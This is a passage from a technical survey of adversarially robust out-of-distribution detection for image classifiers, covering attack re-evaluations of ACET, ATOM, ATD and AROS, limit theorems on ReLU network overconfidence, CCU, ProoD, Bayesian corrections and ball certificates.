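Flat regions are less of a problem for attacks on in-distribution images, because a classifier that predicts well is unlikely to be completely flat around them. Around outliers, training aims for equal probabilities everywhere in the ball, which would make the gradient zero throughout. A gradient search starting at the original image cannot distinguish such a network from one that is also flat there but has high confidence elsewhere in the ball.

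Bitterwolf and colleagues ran into this problem. On digits, random starting points within the large radius often landed in flat regions of their own networks, so they had to choose starting points more carefully. They also started searches from the best images they had found against other networks. Without these transferred images, CEDA would have looked much more robust than it was. Outlier exposure didn't show the same effect, even though its training objective is very similar, so it is hard to predict which networks will look more robust than they are. The researchers warned that some of their adversarial AUROCs might still be too high.

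Later evaluations therefore combine several searches and keep the worst result for each image. Meinke and colleagues used different starting points and added a search that uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

### The re-evaluation of ACET and ATOM

ATOM is a defence that mines the auxiliary collection for useful outliers and trains on perturbed versions of them. According to Meinke and colleagues, its developers claimed near-perfect adversarial AUROCs at radius 8/255, or about 0.031. Meinke and colleagues used a radius of only 0.01 to attack the ATOM and ACET networks that these developers had released. They also retrained both methods with the original code, but used their own network architecture and a different auxiliary collection. Two of Meinke's colleagues, Hein and Bitterwolf, had helped to design ACET.

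The table shows the results on near outliers, with CIFAR-100 as the outliers for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and vice versa.

| Network | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM, released | 93.7 → 14.4 | 64.3 → 0.2 |
| ATOM, retrained | 78.3 → 21.7 | 78.3 → 50.3 |
| ACET, released | 91.2 → 80.5 | 79.8 → 0.2 |
| ACET, retrained | 86.0 → 4.0 | 73.0 → 1.4 |

Most of the claimed robustness disappeared under stronger attacks. The earlier attacks had missed existing high-confidence images because their searches were too weak.

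The important exception is the released ACET network for CIFAR-10, which kept an AUROC of 80.5% against CIFAR-100 and scored higher on the other main collections, including 87.6% on SVHN. Meinke and colleagues note that the released networks generally did worse than their retrained ones, but this one did far better. Its result is consistent with the 74.5% that Bitterwolf and colleagues measured for their own ACET network. Training on perturbed outliers can therefore produce real resistance to strong attacks, at least on CIFAR-10.

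Meinke and colleagues found that training with ACET or ATOM can give inconsistent results, sometimes with hardly any robustness. Their one fairly robust ATOM network, for CIFAR-100, had 68.3% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for outlier exposure. The two successful ACET networks used 80 Million Tiny Images as the auxiliary collection, while the retrained one used OpenImages because its creators had withdrawn Tiny Images over offensive labels. The auxiliary images may explain part of the difference, but the released ACET network for CIFAR-100 also used Tiny Images and had almost no robustness.

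The same network can be robust to attacks on one dataset and not on another. The retrained ACET network for CIFAR-10 kept an AUROC of 92.1% on iSUN, a dataset of scenes, but only 5.6% on test images from OpenImages, the source of its training outliers. A good attack result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of robustness on another.

The false acceptance rate measures an attacker's success against a working detector more directly than AUROC does. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the attack raised it from 52.2% to 99.9% for outlier exposure, from 73.4% to 98.8% for the retrained ATOM network and from 65.4% to 99.5% for the retrained ACET network. A network can have a moderate adversarial AUROC and still accept nearly all attacked images. The more robust ATOM network for CIFAR-100 kept an AUROC of 67.0% on SVHN but accepted 97.4% of the attacked images. This is possible because the threshold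 is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so the detector accepts any outlier with higher confidence than the least confident 5% of them.

### Larger perturbations on both sides

Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked in-distribution images, outliers, or both within a radius of 8/255. Their AUROCs for CIFAR-10 are averages over eight outlier datasets, which range from handwritten digits to Tiny ImageNet. The table shows selected results in percent.

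| Detector | Clean | In-distribution attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, confidence | 97.5 | 44.8 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| ALOE, confidence | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

The vision transformers had excellent scores on clean images but lost almost all of their ability to detect outliers when the attack changed both the in-distribution images and the outliers. The confidence score was more vulnerable to changed outliers, and the Mahalanobis score to changed in-distribution images. A test that changes only one of the two can therefore rank two detectors wrongly for someone who faces the other threat.

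ATD (Adversarially Trained Discriminator) is Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method. It uses features from a classifier that was already trained on attacked images (adversarial training). A generator produces artificial outlier features, and a discriminator network learns to separate in-distribution features from outlier features. During training, the researchers attack the real images, both in-distribution and outlier, but not the generated features, because attacking those made the result worse.

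The researchers used a 10-step attack on most of the competing methods and a 100-step attack on ATD. This is reasonable, because a weak attack that succeeds already shows that a method isn't robust, and only the method that appears robust needs a longer search. But the search used a single random start, so it could have failed because of flat regions. As a check, they tested ATD on images from attacks on seven other detectors, and its AUROC stayed at 86.5% or above.

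Their ATOM results show how much the search matters. They measured an AUROC of 72.8% with attacked outliers for ATOM trained on CIFAR-100. Meinke and colleagues had reduced the AUROC of the released CIFAR-100 ATOM network to 15.0% or less on all four of their main collections, with a radius only a third as large. The collections differ, and the networks may differ too. But a larger radius can never improve the worst case, so the most likely explanation for much of the gap is that the 100-step search missed many high-confidence images.

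### RODEO and AROS

Researchers have continued to propose robust detectors, with *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) among the latest. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) introduces a method called AROS and reports the most striking results for an uncertified defence. Mirzaei and Mathis compared AROS with earlier defences, including RODEO, which relies on auxiliary outliers and a large pretrained model. The attack changed both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images within a radius of 8/255 and used 1,000 steps from each of ten random starts.

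| Method | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 94.2 → 1.6 | 87.5 → 2.0 |
| ALOE | 78.8 → 16.1 | 43.6 → 1.3 |
| ATD | 82.0 → 37.1 | 57.5 → 12.1 |
| RODEO | 75.6 → 37.8 | 61.5 → 29.0 |
| AROS | 88.2 → 80.1 | 74.3 → 67.0 |

ATD's 37.1% is far below the 69.3% reported in its own paper. Mirzaei and Mathis attribute such differences to their stronger attacks and harder outliers, since the earlier average included easy collections such as handwritten digits. The outliers seem to be the main reason, because ATD still scored 68.1% on LSUN and 65.9% on iSUN in the new tests, and both are scene collections from the original average.

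AROS kept a large lead on near outliers, but RODEO was slightly better with LSUN as the outliers for CIFAR-10 (85.1% against 82.4%). Over 15 pairs of datasets, including some with ImageNet at a radius of 4/255, the average AUROC under attack was 74.0% for AROS and 44.4% for RODEO. Mirzaei and Mathis also calculated error rates for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, using a threshold that limits one kind of error to 5%. The attack raised the other kind from 39.3% to 45.2% for AROS and from 42.9% to 81.3% for RODEO.

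AROS starts with an adversarially trained classifier. It fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and draws artificial outliers from the low-density regions, so it needs no auxiliary images. The features z then pass through a layer that changes them over time according to a differential equation, dz/dt = h(z). An equilibrium is a point where h(z) = 0, and it is stable if features that start close to it remain close. The training adds penalties that push familiar inputs and outliers toward separate stable equilibria, so that the effect of a small perturbation dies away. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced these penalties with an ordinary classification loss, the AUROC under attack on CIFAR-100 outliers fell from 80.1% to 17.6%.

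The stability theorems behind this design do not certify a confidence bound over a ball of images with radius 8/255. The relevant theorem covers only a neighbourhood of an equilibrium and does not give its size. For example, dz/dt = z³ − z has an equilibrium at 0 that meets the theorem's condition, because the slope there is −1. A feature that starts at 0.9 returns to 0, but one that starts at 1.1 grows without limit. In AROS, the penalties encourage the condition on the training features but do not guarantee it. The rest of the network may also enlarge a change in the pixels before it reaches the features.

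The evidence for AROS's robustness is therefore still that the attacks failed. Mirzaei and Mathis also tried AutoAttack and an adaptive version of it, which reduced the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 to 78.9% and 76.4%, respectively. These drops are much smaller than ATOM's when others attacked it. But the results come from AROS's own developers, as ATOM's first results did, and a better search for attacks could still lower the AUROC.

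## Theorems about confidence far from the training data

A proof can establish how a ReLU network's confidence behaves as an input moves off to infinity, whereas an attack can only search finite distances. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction. Later work proves the opposite limit for modified networks.

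### Why ReLU networks become certain

If we fix which ReLU units are on (positive input) and which are off (negative input), every layer only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. The whole network is then affine, so each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns, so it divides the input space into finitely many regions and applies one affine function in each. The regions are convex, which means a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it. Convolutions, residual connections, pooling and leaky ReLUs preserve this structure.

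Take any input x other than zero and follow the ray βx outwards as β grows. The proof has three steps.

1. The ray ends in a single region. Because each region is convex, the ray cannot leave a region and come back to it later. There are finitely many regions, so the ray changes region finitely many times, and from some β onwards it stays in the last one.
2. In that last region, the logit of class k is β(vₖ·x) + cₖ, where the vector vₖ and the number cₖ no longer change. Let m be the class with the largest vₖ·x. Its lead over any other class k is

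$$f_m(\beta x) - f_k(\beta x) = \beta\,(v_m - v_k)\cdot x + c_m - c_k,$$

which grows linearly with β.

3. The confidence is at least the probability of class m, which is

$$p_m(\beta x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \ne m} e^{-(f_m(\beta x) - f_k(\beta x))}}.$$

Every exponent tends to minus infinity, so the sum vanishes and the confidence tends to 1.

Step 2 requires one class to have a strictly larger slope than all the others. Hein and colleagues ensure this by assuming that no two classes have the same vector vₖ in any region, and by stating the result for "almost any" x, which excludes the directions in which two different vectors give equal slopes. Those directions lie on finitely many hyperplanes, so a randomly chosen direction lies on none of them with probability 1. The proof uses the assumption that the vectors differ only in the region where the ray ends.

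A network with one input, one ReLU unit and two classes illustrates the theorem and its condition. Its first logit is 0.5·max(0, x) − 1 and its second is 0. For positive x, the logit gap is 0.5x − 1, so the classes tie at x = 2, and confidence is 73% at x = 4, 98% at x = 10 and almost exactly 100% at x = 40. For negative x, the unit is off and the gap is always −1, so confidence stays at 73% however far out the input lies. Both logits have slope zero there, which violates the condition.

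Hein and colleagues thought that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate this condition, and they did not explain how training could cause a violation. GOOD, the certified network from the chimpanzee example, seems to violate it as a side effect of its training, which explains its low confidence along random lines. In every far region that Meinke and colleagues examined, all the units in GOOD's last hidden layer were off, so its logits were constant, like those of the small network for negative x. Some of these units may still switch on in other directions.

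The usual corrections to the softmax do not prevent high confidence far from the training data. Dividing the logits in the small network by a temperature of 1,000 makes the gap (0.5x − 1)/1,000, so the confidence reaches 98% at x = 8,002 instead of x = 10, but it still approaches 100% as x grows. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, because these inputs have high confidence.

The theorem does not specify how far out the last region begins, which can be extremely far in a network with many regions. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) takes training into account and proves that the predictions of very wide, fully connected ReLU networks trained by gradient descent converge to linear functions along every direction from the origin.

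The limit depends on the architecture, as Hein and colleagues showed with a second theorem about radial basis function networks. These calculate each logit from distances to the training points:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$$

Far from every training point, all the exponentials are close to zero. So are all the logits, and the confidence is close to 1/K. The theorem also gives a distance. Let A be the largest value of Σₗ|wₖₗ − wⱼₗ| over all pairs of classes k and j. Every class probability is within δ of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training point is at least

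$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\delta)}.$$

With ten classes, A = 10 and γ = 1, a distance of 2.16 is enough to keep the confidence at or below 11%. But image classifiers are not usually radial basis function networks, so later methods attach a similar distance-based component to a ReLU network.

### CCU: letting densities decide when to trust the classifier

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, introduced Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU). It leaves the ReLU classifier in place and mixes its output with the uniform distribution. If q_k(x) is the classifier's probability for class k, the final probability is

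$$p_k(x) = \frac{q_k(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

Here p_in and p_out estimate the density of in-distribution and out-distribution inputs around x, and λ is the assumed ratio of outliers to ordinary inputs, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. The output is nearly the classifier's own where p_in is much larger than p_out, and nearly 1/K for every class where p_out is much larger. Mixing reduces the differences between class probabilities but keeps their order, so the predicted class never changes.

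Both densities are Gaussian mixtures, sums of bell-shaped components around learned centres:

$$p_{\text{in}}(x) = \sum_j a_j \exp\Big(-\frac{d(x,\mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\Big), \qquad p_{\text{out}}(x) = \sum_l b_l \exp\Big(-\frac{d(x,\nu_l)^2}{2\theta_l^2}\Big)$$

Meinke and Hein chose Gaussian mixtures because their values far from the data can be controlled, although modern generative networks usually model images better. They trained two mixtures, each with 100 components, together with the classifier.

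The theorem requires the smallest out-distribution component width, θ, to exceed the largest in-distribution component width, σ. Suppose each mixture has a single component centred at 0, with σ = 1 and θ = 2, and that a ten-class classifier is 100% confident on every input. At x = 0, the in-distribution density is twice the out-distribution density, and CCU's confidence is 70%. The confidence falls to 38% at x = 2, 16% at x = 3 and 10.02% at x = 5. If we swap the two widths, the in-distribution density at x = 5 is almost 6,000 times the out-distribution density, and CCU's confidence is 99.98%. Meinke and Hein enforced the condition during training by keeping every θ at least twice the largest σ.

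#### The explicit distance

Theorem 3.1 gives a distance beyond which no class probability exceeds (1 + δ)/K, for any δ above zero. For an input z, let x* be the nearest training input. Let μ and σ belong to the in-distribution component with the smallest d(z, μⱼ)/σⱼ, and let ν, θ and b belong to the out-distribution component that contributes least at z. With Δ = θ²/σ² − 1, the condition in the paper's appendix is

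$$d(z,x^*) \ge d(x^*,\mu) + d(\mu,\nu)\Big[\frac{2}{\Delta} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\Big] + \frac{\theta}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\sqrt{\log\Big(\frac{K-1}{\delta\lambda}\cdot\frac{\sum_j a_j}{b}\Big)}.$$

The paper's main text omits λ, which makes no difference when λ = 1, as in the experiments. A larger λ shortens the required distance because it gives outliers a higher prior probability in the model.

The proof begins with the worst classifier, which gives one class 100%. Even then,

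$$p_k(z) \le \frac{1}{K}\Big(1 + \frac{K-1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{in}}(z)}{p_{\text{out}}(z)}\Big),$$

so it is enough to make the density ratio at most δλ/(K − 1). Next, Meinke and Hein bound p_in from above by its slowest-falling exponential times the sum of all the weights aⱼ, and p_out from below by a single component. The triangle inequality, d(z, ν) ≤ d(z, μ) + d(μ, ν), turns the requirement into a quadratic inequality in d(z, μ). The three terms in the distance allow for the gap between the training input and its component, the gap between the two components' centres, and the further distance needed for the in-distribution density to become negligible.

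The last term appears to lack a factor of √2. The quadratic inequality has the leading coefficient 1/(2σ²) − 1/(2θ²), whose reciprocal is 2θ²/Δ, but the printed formula has θ²/Δ under the square root. The example above confirms the error. With a training input at 0 and δ = 0.1, the printed formula gives a distance of 2.63, where the confidence is 21.7% instead of the guaranteed 11%. Multiplying by √2 gives 3.72, where the confidence is 10.99%. The error doesn't affect the limit, since any finite distance is enough to prove that the confidence tends to 1/K.

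#### What the mixture does in many dimensions

In the one-dimensional example, the confidence declines gradually. With 3,072 dimensions, the same two components make it drop almost abruptly. The in-distribution density at the centre is 2³⁰⁷² times the out-distribution density, because the narrower component is twice as concentrated in every dimension. The two densities are equal at a distance of 75.35σ from the centre, and the bound on the confidence is already down to 11% at 75.43σ. An outlier at 70σ would therefore get nearly the same confidence as the classifier alone would give it, although points drawn from the in-distribution component typically lie at about 55σ.

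These distances are only an illustration, because CCU's real mixtures have many components with different centres. But they help explain why CCU fails under attack near the data even though its theorem about distant inputs is correct. Meinke and colleagues give the related explanation that Gaussian mixtures are not powerful enough to model complex images.

The guarantee only slightly reduced performance in ordinary use. On CIFAR-10, CCU's classification error was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for the unmodified classifier, and its AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 94.2%, compared with 95.3% for outlier exposure. But CCU also gave some genuine images almost uniform probabilities. Meinke and Hein report that 5.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images had confidence below 11%. A threshold that accepts 95% of these images must therefore be below 11%, so proving that an outlier's confidence is at most 11% would not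 ensure its rejection. The lowest confidence on any test image was 10.01%, and an outlier far enough from the training data does receive a lower confidence than that.

### ProoD: a discriminator with negative output weights

ProoD, the later design by Meinke and colleagues, replaces the two densities with a second ReLU network, called the discriminator. This outputs a number g(x), and s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))) is its probability that the input is in-distribution. The final probabilities are

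$$p_k(x) = q_k(x)\,s(x) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - s(x)\big),$$

so the confidence is at most 1/K + s(x)(K − 1)/K, whatever the classifier does. To get uniform confidence in the limit, it is enough to make g tend to minus infinity.

Without further restrictions, g could tend to plus infinity, since a ReLU discriminator is also affine far from the training data. ProoD prevents this by making all the weights in the discriminator's last layer negative. The layer before it must use the ordinary ReLU, so that its outputs h₁, h₂, … are never negative. Once a ray βx has entered its last region, these outputs have the form βUx + d, where the matrix U and the vector d are fixed. No component of Ux can be negative, because the corresponding output would eventually fall below zero. If at least one component is positive, the corresponding output grows without limit. Because its weight is negative, g then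 tends to minus infinity and s tends to zero. This is Theorem 1 in the ProoD paper, which requires Ux ≠ 0. With leaky ReLUs in that layer, the outputs could become negative and the argument would fail.

For example, suppose a ten-class network has one input, two last-layer features max(0, x − 1) and max(0, −x − 1), and g equal to 3 minus twice their sum. At x = 0, both features are zero, so g = 3, s is 95.3%, and the confidence can be as high as 95.7%. At x = 5 or x = −5, one feature equals 4 and the other is zero, so g = −5 and the confidence is at most 10.6%. If we remove the second feature, no feature grows as x decreases, so Ux = 0 in that direction. Then g stays at 3, and the confidence can stay at 95.7% however negative x becomes.

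Even in such a direction, the confidence cannot approach 100%. The features are never negative and their weights are never positive, so g cannot exceed the constant in its last layer, which is 3 in the example. This caps the confidence at every input, although the cap may be too close to 100% to be useful.

Meinke and colleagues tested in two ways whether their trained discriminators satisfy Ux ≠ 0 in every direction, but did not prove it. The first test was the one along 100 random lines from CIFAR-100 images, where ProoD's average confidence fell to the uniform level. The theorem's argument also covers such lines, with the line's direction in place of x. If Ux were zero for more than about 3% of random directions, the chance of 100 random directions including none of them would be below 5%.

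Random directions could miss a small set of exceptions, so they also searched for exceptions directly. They placed random starting points on a sphere of radius 100 around the origin and followed the gradient of g uphill for 20,000 steps, returning to the sphere after each step. They then increased the radius to 1,000 and took another 20,000 steps. Finally, they followed 100 of the resulting directions further outwards and recorded the highest value of s among them at each distance, which still fell to zero. The search targeted exactly the condition that the theorem leaves unproved, although finding no exceptions does not prove it.

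CCU's theorem covers all directions and gives an explicit distance, while ProoD's requires the condition on Ux and gives only a limit. However, ProoD's discriminator can also provide confidence certificates near an outlier.

### Bayesian networks: averaging over uncertain weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas ordinary training gives each weight a single value. Its prediction is the average over networks drawn from that distribution. If the training data leave the slope of a logit uncertain, that logit's uncertainty grows with distance from the data, which counteracts the effect of the logit's growth on confidence.

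Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed this for two classes, assuming that the weights follow a normal distribution. Let m(x) be the mean of the logit gap and v(x) its variance. A standard formula, the probit approximation, gives the confidence as

$$\text{Conf}(x) \approx S\!\left(\frac{|m(x)|}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}}\right), \qquad S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

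Far out along a ray, m grows in proportion to β and v in proportion to β², so the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate and the confidence tends to a constant below 1. If only the last layer's weights are uncertain, with mean w and covariance Σ, that constant is at most S(‖w‖/√(πλ_min/8)), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. Kristiadi and colleagues prove a similar bound for uncertainty in all the weights.

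This result rules out a limit of 100%, but it does not ensure low confidence. Suppose the gap is again 0.5x − 1, but the slope is uncertain, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The limit is then 83%. If the data determine the slope more precisely, reducing the standard deviation to 0.1, the limit rises to 99.97%. More training data can therefore push the limit towards 100%. A wider initial distribution over the weights lowers the limit, but also lowers confidence on familiar inputs.

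To get a uniform limit, the variance has to grow faster than β². *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) achieves this by adding a zero-mean random function to each logit. In one dimension, this function is the sum of infinitely many ReLU units with independent random weights and kinks at regular intervals all the way out. As the input moves outwards, more of these units switch on, and the variance of their sum grows in proportion to x³. The mean of the logit does not change, and the added variance is negligible near the origin, where the method assumes the data lie after rescaling. The method can be applied to a Bayesian network that has already been trained, without retraining it.

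The table applies the probit approximation to the logit gap 0.5x − 1. The second row uses a slope with standard deviation 0.5, and the third adds a variance of 0.01x³.

| Model | x = 4 | x = 10 | x = 40 | x = 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 73% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uncertain slope | 65% | 77% | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| Uncertain slope and added variance | 64% | 74% | 72% | 56% | 50% |

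The approach to 50% is slow, because the argument of S shrinks only like 1/√x.

The theorem for the infinite-feature extension shows that confidence approaches 1/K far from the training data, for any number of classes K. It relies on a multi-class version of the probit approximation and treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights. The limit does not seem to depend on the probit approximation, because the added noise dominates the logits far from the data and is independent and equally strong for every class, so each class is equally likely to have the largest logit. The linear treatment is exact when only the last layer's weights are uncertain and approximate otherwise.

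Practical implementations average a finite number of random outputs. Far from the data, each output gives almost 100% probability to some class, so the average is close to uniform only if there are many outputs. With ten classes and 100 outputs, the most frequent class would typically get about 15%, rather than the uniform 10%.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested the limit by multiplying test images by increasing factors. The original Bayesian networks did not reach uniform confidence on any of four image datasets, and their confidence on handwritten digits stayed far above 10%. The extended networks reached uniform confidence at fairly small factors.

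This had little effect on ordinary outliers for CIFAR-10. Averaged over five outlier collections, the error rate FPR95 was 29.8% for the original Bayesian network and 29.6% for the extended one, tuned on in-distribution images alone. Tuning on noise images as well lowered the extended network's rate to 24.2%. On handwritten digits, the extension reduced the rate from 24.8% to 3.9% even without noise images. But the extended networks also added random functions in the hidden layers to improve results closer to the data, so even the improvement on digits is not evidence that a better limit alone improves detection.

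### Images cannot move to infinity

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image place it in a box where no two points are more than √3072, or about 55, apart. A ray βx leaves the box once the brightest value exceeds 1. If the image x already contains a value of 1, as photographs commonly do, the ray is outside the box for every β above 1. The limit theorems therefore describe a part of the ray that contains no images. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason.

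They measured how much this matters by multiplying random noise images by increasingly large factors until the network reached 99.9% confidence. They then clipped the images back into the box by setting all values above 1 to 1, and counted how many still had confidence above 95%. They did this for ordinary networks and for networks trained with ACET on perturbed noise.

| Training dataset | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Clipped images above 95%, ordinary | Clipped images above 95%, ACET |
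|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

As the theorem predicts, some scaling factor was always large enough to make the network confident, even for ACET. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, scaling a typical noise image by the median factor of 8.1 moves it by about 227, four times the longest distance within the box. Clipping then sets about 88% of the values to 1, leaving a mostly white image with scattered darker values. The ordinary network was still confident on nearly all of these images, so clipping inputs does not make an ordinary network safe.

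The CIFAR-100 results show most clearly that confidence far outside the box was a poor guide to confidence inside it. The ordinary and ACET networks reached 99.9% confidence at the same median factor, so they were equally overconfident outside the box. After clipping, the ordinary network still had high confidence on almost all the images, while the ACET network had high confidence on none. However, the experiment did not search for the image in the box with the highest confidence, so it does not show that ACET has low confidence throughout the box.

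A guarantee that holds beyond an explicit distance is more useful than one that holds only in the limit, because it may already apply inside the box. CCU measures distance relative to how much the training images vary in each direction. Natural images vary a lot in overall brightness and very little in fine, random detail, so a small amount of such detail counts as a large distance. A step in the direction of least variation can count up to 1,000 times as much as an equally long step in the direction of greatest variation. This is why CCU can have a provable confidence bound below 11% on uniform noise and in a region around it.

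Asymptotic results matter more for inputs without a fixed range, such as laboratory values or sensor readings. If someone enters a weight in grams where the network expects kilograms, that input becomes 1,000 times too large. The ReLU theorem's argument then applies as that input grows and the others stay fixed, provided the growth raises one class's score more than any other's. A range check would catch this mistake, but a suitable range is harder to set when extreme values can be genuine.

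### Drift towards a constant prediction

The ReLU theorem suggests that networks should be more confident on less familiar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, observed the opposite tendency. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved closer to one constant output, and this output was often close to the best prediction a network could make without looking at the input. They call this the optimal constant solution:

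$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

The constant prediction that minimizes cross-entropy loss gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. With ten equally common classes, each gets 10%, the lowest possible confidence. If 90% of the training images belong to one class, the constant prediction has 90% confidence, so a network that drifts towards it becomes more confident on many inputs.

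Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight image and text datasets, with several network architectures and three loss functions. For each pair of training and test datasets, they trained a small model to tell the two apart and used its average score to measure how unfamiliar the test data was. They then measured the average difference between the network's predictions and the optimal constant solution. This difference tended to shrink as the test data became less familiar. Networks that predicted a number with an uncertainty range gave wider ranges on less familiar inputs, so the pattern is not just a general shrinking of the outputs.

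Their explanation is that training aligns the network's weight matrices with the directions in which the features of familiar inputs lie. Features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so the matrices pass on less of them and the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on each layer's constants (biases). When they set the features in a late layer to zero, the remaining constants produced an output close to the optimal constant solution.

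The drift can produce cautious decisions. In one setup, the network predicted the reward for each answer, where the correct class earned 1, a wrong class earned −4 and declining to answer earned 0. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining. A network that reverts to this prediction therefore declines to answer.

Both findings can be true because they concern different inputs. Kang and colleagues mostly used corrupted, restyled or newly collected inputs with familiar labels, such as sketches of ImageNet classes, while the ReLU theorem describes inputs scaled up without limit. Their mathematical analysis covers ReLU networks without bias terms, on inputs of length at most 1. Multiplying an input to such a network by β multiplies its output by β. Suppose the logit gap between two classes is 5 for a familiar photograph and 0.2 for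 a noise image, giving confidences of 99% and 55%, consistent with the drift. Multiplying the noise image by 30 raises its gap to 6 and its confidence to 99.8%, as the ReLU theorem predicts.

The drift also holds only on average, and Kang and colleagues name adversarial inputs as one exception. This is consistent with the attacks that found high-confidence inputs close to low-confidence outliers. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot yet say exactly when the drift occurs or how strong it is.

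In older measurements by Hein and colleagues, confidence fell only partway on images from unfamiliar classes. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, 76.4% on CIFAR-100, 80.0% on house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed noise. None of the three outlier averages came close to 10%, the lowest possible confidence with ten classes, and the noise, which looks least like a photograph, had the highest.

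## Certificates over a ball around an out-distribution point

The limit theorems describe inputs far from any image, and the drift towards a constant prediction holds only on average. Neither limits the confidence of a slightly altered chimpanzee photograph. A certificate over the ball around that photograph does, and a detector can rely on it if four conditions hold:

- The centre of the ball is an out-distribution input.
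- The norm and radius are strict enough that every other input in the ball is out-distribution too.
- The bound is sound, which means that no point in the ball has a higher confidence than the bound.
- The bound lies below a threshold that nearly all in-distribution inputs exceed.

A proof about the network can only establish whether the confidence bound holds over the ball. People have to judge what the images in the ball depict, and the threshold has to be tested on in-distribution data to see whether it works.

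### Choosing the centre, norm and radius

Researchers normally use labels to decide whether a centre is out-distribution, but labels can be misleading. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested digit classifiers on handwritten letters. The version of GOOD with the strictest training had its highest average confidence on "i" and "l", which often look like a 1. Proven low confidence on such a letter would be a defect, because the picture could just as well be a genuine 1. Mislabelled benchmark images cause the same problem. A low-confidence certificate around the photograph of the desert road would prove that the classifier cannot confidently identify the pole there, even though pole is one of its classes.

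A suitable radius depends on the data. Bitterwolf and colleagues used 0.3 for handwritten digits, 0.03 for house numbers and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. The handwritten digits are mostly pure white on pure black, so after a change of 0.3 a white stroke stays at 0.7 or above and the background at 0.3 or below. At a radius of 0.5, the stroke can disappear, and the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey picture. In a colour photograph, a change of 0.3 can destroy much of the detail.

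The norm determines which changes count as small. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel hardly changes what a person sees, but if any two horizontally adjacent pixel values differ by more than 0.01, the shifted image is outside the l∞ ball of radius 0.01 around the original. Brightening the whole picture by 0.02 also puts it outside the ball. A certificate over that ball doesn't apply to either changed image.

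*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) proposes a test based on an input's distance to the nearest training example in the network's internal features. Its guarantee for detecting adversarial examples holds only when the perturbation exceeds a minimum size, whereas a ball certificate covers every perturbation up to a maximum size.

### What a certificate tells an operator

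Let U(z) be the certified bound for the ball of radius ε around z, and suppose the detector accepts inputs with confidence t or higher. Then

$$\text{Conf}(x) \ge t \ \text{ and } \ U(z) < t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \|x - z\|_\infty > \varepsilon.$$

An accepted input is not within ε of any point whose certificate is below the threshold. With a threshold of 30%, for example, GOOD80 cannot accept an almost invisible alteration of the chimpanzee photograph, because the certificate for that photograph is 22.7%. With a threshold of 20%, the certificate no longer rules this out.

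The accepted image may still be an outlier. It may come from an outlier without a low certificate, or from a certified outlier that an attacker changed by more than ε. It may also be an unaltered outlier. The ball includes its centre, so U(z) cannot be lower than the confidence at z. If an unaltered outlier gets 90% confidence, no proof technique can certify it below 90%, and a detector with a 70% threshold accepts it. Certificates therefore do not replace good performance on unaltered outliers.

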